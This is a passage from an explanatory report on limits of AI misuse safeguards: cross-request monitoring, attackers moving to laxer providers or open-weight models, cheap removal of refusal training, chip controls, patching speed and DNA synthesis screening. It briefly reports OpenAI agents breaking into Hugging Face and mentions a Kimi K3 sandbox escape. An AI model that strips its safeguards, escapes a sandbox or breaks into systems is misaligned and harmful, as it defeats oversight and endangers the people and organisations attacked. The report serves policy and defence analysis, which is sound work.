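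Monitoring across requests also raises a privacy problem. To notice a pattern that develops over months, a company has to keep some of a user's requests for that long and have people read the suspicious ones. Redwood suggests removing some personal details before review. It thinks companies should tell people not to expect privacy when they use powerful models, just as they wouldn't expect it when emailing a contractor. It also concedes that privacy concerns could prevent such monitoring on a company's main service.

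OpenAI's scrambled identifiers keep users' names private but make bans easier to escape. If two developers use different codes for the same person, OpenAI may not realise that a user it blocked in one app is still active in another. To enforce bans across apps, a company would have to collect more information about all its users.

### Users who go to a laxer company

An attacker can also respond to strong safeguards by switching to another company's model. If one model's safeguards take five hours to get past and those of an equally useful model take 30 minutes, the attacker can choose the second and be delayed by only 30 minutes. The effect of one company's safeguards therefore depends on how much better its model is than the least protected alternative.

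Competition can make this worse. A biologist banned by mistake may prefer a company that rarely bans anyone, and so may colleagues who hear about the ban. Companies could make it harder for attackers to switch by sharing information about banned users, but a researcher banned by mistake might then lose access at every company.

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, because any given capability gets cheaper to reproduce over time. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay cheap, easy access to dangerous capabilities. Governments and companies can use that time to strengthen their defences. The length of the delay depends on how soon a less protected model reaches the same level of capability.

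## What can be done when no provider controls the model?

An attacker who can't get past a company's safeguards can wait for an open-weight model that does the same job. If getting past the safeguards would take six months and a comparable open model will appear in four, the safeguards delay the attacker by four months at most.

Someone who runs a downloaded model pays only for hardware and electricity, and nobody counts or screens their requests or can ban them. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that researchers could remove such safeguards easily and cheaply.

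Running the largest models privately is still expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, running the model two hours a day for 60 days would cost a novice $8,400, compared with $120 for the boiler consultation on Opus 5.5. A smaller model such as gpt-oss-120b, compressed to half a byte per parameter, would fit on one chip and cost $240 for the same hours.

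Users can avoid most of that cost by paying a hosting company per token to run an open-weight model, as AISI did for its tests. The host can screen requests and ban customers, but a banned customer can move to another host or to private hardware.

Some dangerous users choose closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria mostly use closed models to plan attacks. Safeguards on closed models can therefore still matter when open alternatives exist.

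### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI compared the release dates of open-weight and closed models that did about equally well on its cyber tests.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it resembles | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
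| Simulated networks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Does worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises the lag as four to seven months, which doesn't reflect the last row. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few networks.

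Results for Kimi K3, which came out after these tests, show how much the lag depends on the measure. It completed The Last Ones once, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. But The Decoder reports that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. An attacker who needs one success and can pay for many attempts may be only about three months behind the frontier. But neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 would have given an attacker the most serious kind of browser exploit.

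The lag on general ability is similar. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, so an average can hide large differences between tasks.

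AISI warns that its cyber results support no conclusions about other capabilities. RAND doesn't say how many months open-weight models lag in biology, but describes those it tested as quite comparable to frontier models. A novice may not need the best model, just one that seldom gives wrong advice. Newer closed models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled volunteers in the Active Site laboratory trial. Open models may soon avoid those mistakes too, if they don't already, but the trial didn't include any open models.

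Developers often publish models without the testing that would settle such questions. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation for open models and reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four standards, and most met none.

### Small models on cheap hardware

Some kinds of misuse don't need a model close to the frontier. In *Small models, big threats* (January 2026), Puri estimated the hardware needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns using open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Starting from real cases, such as automated disinformation about Brexit, Puri broke each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured the computing needed for each piece on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. Puri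 then ran simulations that varied uncertain details, such as the length of a fake voicemail.

A single V100 or Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could supply the compute in most of the estimates. Ten V100s, which Puri says a buyer could get on eBay for thousands of dollars, would be enough for even the highest estimates. US export controls applied to neither chip.

This is good evidence that hardware wouldn't stop such a campaign, but not that the campaign would work. Puri ran no campaigns and accepts that models this small may not be good enough for all of them. Other research cited in the paper suggests they are good enough for some, because models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. The study doesn't cover weapons advice or agents that break into networks.

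Fake dating personas sent 2.36 million messages through Claude. If each was 100 tokens long, a 30-billion-parameter model would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations to write them all. One H100 could do that in under five days at 3.5% utilisation, not counting the time to read the other side of the conversations.

Small models are also improving. Puri analysed benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach one particular average score had fallen about tenfold in a year. If that rate applied to Kimi K3, a model with 28 billion parameters could match it in two years, and the user would need one chip instead of 35. Progress may be slower than this, because developers can train small models to do well on particular tests, and no model in the data scored above 52%.

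### Controlling chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes keeping advanced chips and the most capable models away from terrorists and other weaker actors. Governments would track high-end chips and enforce export controls, and developers would protect their models from theft. The LessWrong reply, which said that weapons advice takes only a trivial amount of computing, was responding to a reader's comment that drew on this proposal.

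The reply is right about advice. A private copy of gpt-oss-120b, running on one chip at 50 tokens a second, could complete the consultation's 1,000 exchanges in about 111 hours, or less than two hours a day over 60 days. That allows 20,000 tokens per exchange, including hidden reasoning. To prevent this, a government would have to keep single chips and powerful desktop computers out of private hands.

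A limit low enough to block the harmful campaigns would also block a lot of legitimate work. Puri also measured ordinary uses of AI, including transcribing customer calls, predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems, and each took more computing than any of the campaigns.

Agents need more chips, but still not many. The estimates below use the earlier assumptions of 49 billion active parameters and 100 million tokens per attack. The lower figures are for hardware that stores earlier results, and they exclude the computation needed to compare new tokens with a long record.

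| Attempted attacks | H100-hours with stored results | H100-hours without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 30 | 15 | 230 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 78,000 |

Thirty attempts, about the number of organisations GTG-1002 attacked, would take at most ten days of one chip's time. The attacker would need enough chips to hold the model, though, and 35 chips would finish the work in about seven hours. At the higher estimate, 10,000 attempts in a month would need about 110 chips. A criminal group might struggle to buy that many but could rent them. Chip controls can therefore limit how many organisations a poorly equipped attacker hits at once, but they are unlikely to stop it from breaking into one.

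Export controls on chips may do more by limiting who can train a powerful model, since a model has to be trained before anyone can download it. But Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that the US bars from export to China. Business Standard reports that the company hasn't responded. If the accusation is true, the controls may have slowed the training but didn't prevent it. Once one developer gets enough chips and publishes the model, others can use it without the chips needed to train their own.

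### Who gets a new capability first

Training a model to a fixed level of ability also gets cheaper, so each year more developers can afford it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) call this the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Developers can also get more ability for the same budget (the performance effect). Those that spend the most benefit from this too, so they usually reach new capabilities first.

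A simple calculation shows how long others might wait. If the leader spends *r* times as much as a smaller group, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the smaller group reaches the leader's present level after

ln(*r*) ÷ ln(*g*) years

If efficiency triples every year, a group with a thousandth of the leader's budget must wait 6.3 years to train a model as capable as the leader's is now. This assumes, as Pilz and colleagues do, that groups can use only models they train themselves. A group that downloads an open-weight model can skip most of the wait, so the recent lag of about four months between leading and open-weight models matters much more than the group's budget.

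The leaders' head start is useful only if they discover what their models can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss a dangerous capability until the public has access to it. A stronger model also can't always undo the harm done with a weaker one. For example, the best protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a less capable one.

The head start can also disappear on tasks where extra computing stops helping. If the quality of advice on laboratory work levels off, as the quality of healthcare answers did in AISI's tests, open models could catch up on that kind of advice while still trailing on other tasks. Specialised biology models may need little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

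### Patching software faster

For cyberattacks, AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Software companies with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers have equally capable models without safeguards. Their customers then have to install the fixes. Suppose an attacker's hardware can complete three runs a day, and each run has a 10% chance of success, the rate at which Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones. If the runs are independent, the attacker has a 99% chance of at least one success when customers take two weeks to install a fix (42 runs), and a 47% chance when they take two days (six runs).

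An attacker with ten times as much hardware could make 60 attempts in those two days and would almost certainly succeed. Chip controls and fast patching therefore work better together than alone.

Patching mostly stops criminals who rely on known flaws and move on when an attack fails. It can also stop a state from using those flaws, but not from using flaws that only the state knows about. It doesn't help when an attacker has a stolen password. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to strengthen their basic security and use AI in their defences.

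Restricting open models could hurt defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the work as an attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes this case and a July letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked policymakers not to prohibit open models. Some signatories profit from the use of open models, but the Hugging Face case supports their argument that defenders need them.

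### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs materials as well as advice. Laboratories often order DNA from companies that build sequences on request. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check the customer before deciding whether to fulfil, delay or refuse the order. This screening works the same way whether the customer used Claude, a private copy of Kimi K3 or no AI at all.

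American companies that sell DNA have mostly screened orders voluntarily. Gammack explains the weakness of this in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that screens may lose the sale to a competitor that doesn't.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

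- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence, with software that NIST has verified
- check who their customers are
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years

The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who violate the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and violations can also count against their whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

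A lone novice working at home is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the rule may miss the person screening is best able to stop, unless suppliers choose to screen private customers too. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would go further, and NTI wants legislators to combine them into a law that covers every supplier. In a June open letter, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also called for mandatory screening.

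Biosecurity experts gave the policy mixed reviews, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but worries that people could evade the check by splitting up their orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy leaves existing benchtop machines in use and that people can modify DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford isn't sure that NIST will have the money to do its part in time.

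Screening software also has to recognise dangerous sequences that don't resemble known ones. *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (ScholarPeer, 2026) recounts that researchers found existing tools missed some sequences designed with AI, and later improved the tools. On 13 October, an American standard was due to change from checking what a sequence resembles to checking what it does. Ram (2026) reported on 2 October, in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, that the government still hadn't issued the promised guidance. The November policy makes NIST responsible for defining dangerous sequences.

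Screening is easier to evade when an attacker knows which providers don't do it. The goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) include having more than 80% of providers screen orders and 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences. If 80% of providers screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, a randomly chosen provider would stop it 72% of the time. But a customer who knew which providers didn't screen could avoid any check by ordering from one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to avoid revealing which providers might let an order through.

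Some of those providers will be abroad. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China and recommends adding screening to US-China talks on AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies might voluntarily adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. Screening by foreign companies would help against people who order from them, but not against a state that can make its own DNA.

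### Different barriers for different attackers

RAND (2026) published a plan in August that combines DNA screening with other barriers. Three of its nine measures restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and a fourth expands screening of biological materials and the people who buy them. Three more aim to deter attacks by giving early warning, identifying the attacker and responding rapidly to outbreaks. The last two monitor AI use in real time and share warning signs between companies and governments.

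The plan distinguishes attackers who are easy to block from those who are easy to deter. A lone person with little money or training may give up if they can't get information or materials. A state can get both, but has more to lose if others trace an attack to it. ScholarPeer reports that ideologically driven groups, unlike states, are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

Someone who runs a model at home avoids the monitoring of AI use but may still leave traces when buying DNA or equipment. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that purchases that each look harmless to the seller can look suspicious to someone who sees them all. No single company can combine those records, so the plan depends on a shared system that would also collect a lot of information about honest scientists. Steph Guerra, the lead author, also says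 it's unclear whether anyone can give open models safeguards that users can't remove.

The plan covers only attacks roughly ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, so it may not suit smaller ones. The hardest measures would take more than four years to build, and several would lose much of their effect if the US acted alone. Open-weight models will probably overtake today's closed ones long before those measures are ready.

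Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and to study how to keep AI from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Hindustan Times reports that it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, with Google DeepMind as a research partner. Although the lab has no power to stop an attacker directly, its medical research could, if it succeeds, reduce the harm from an attack by a novice, a trained group or a state, whichever model they used.
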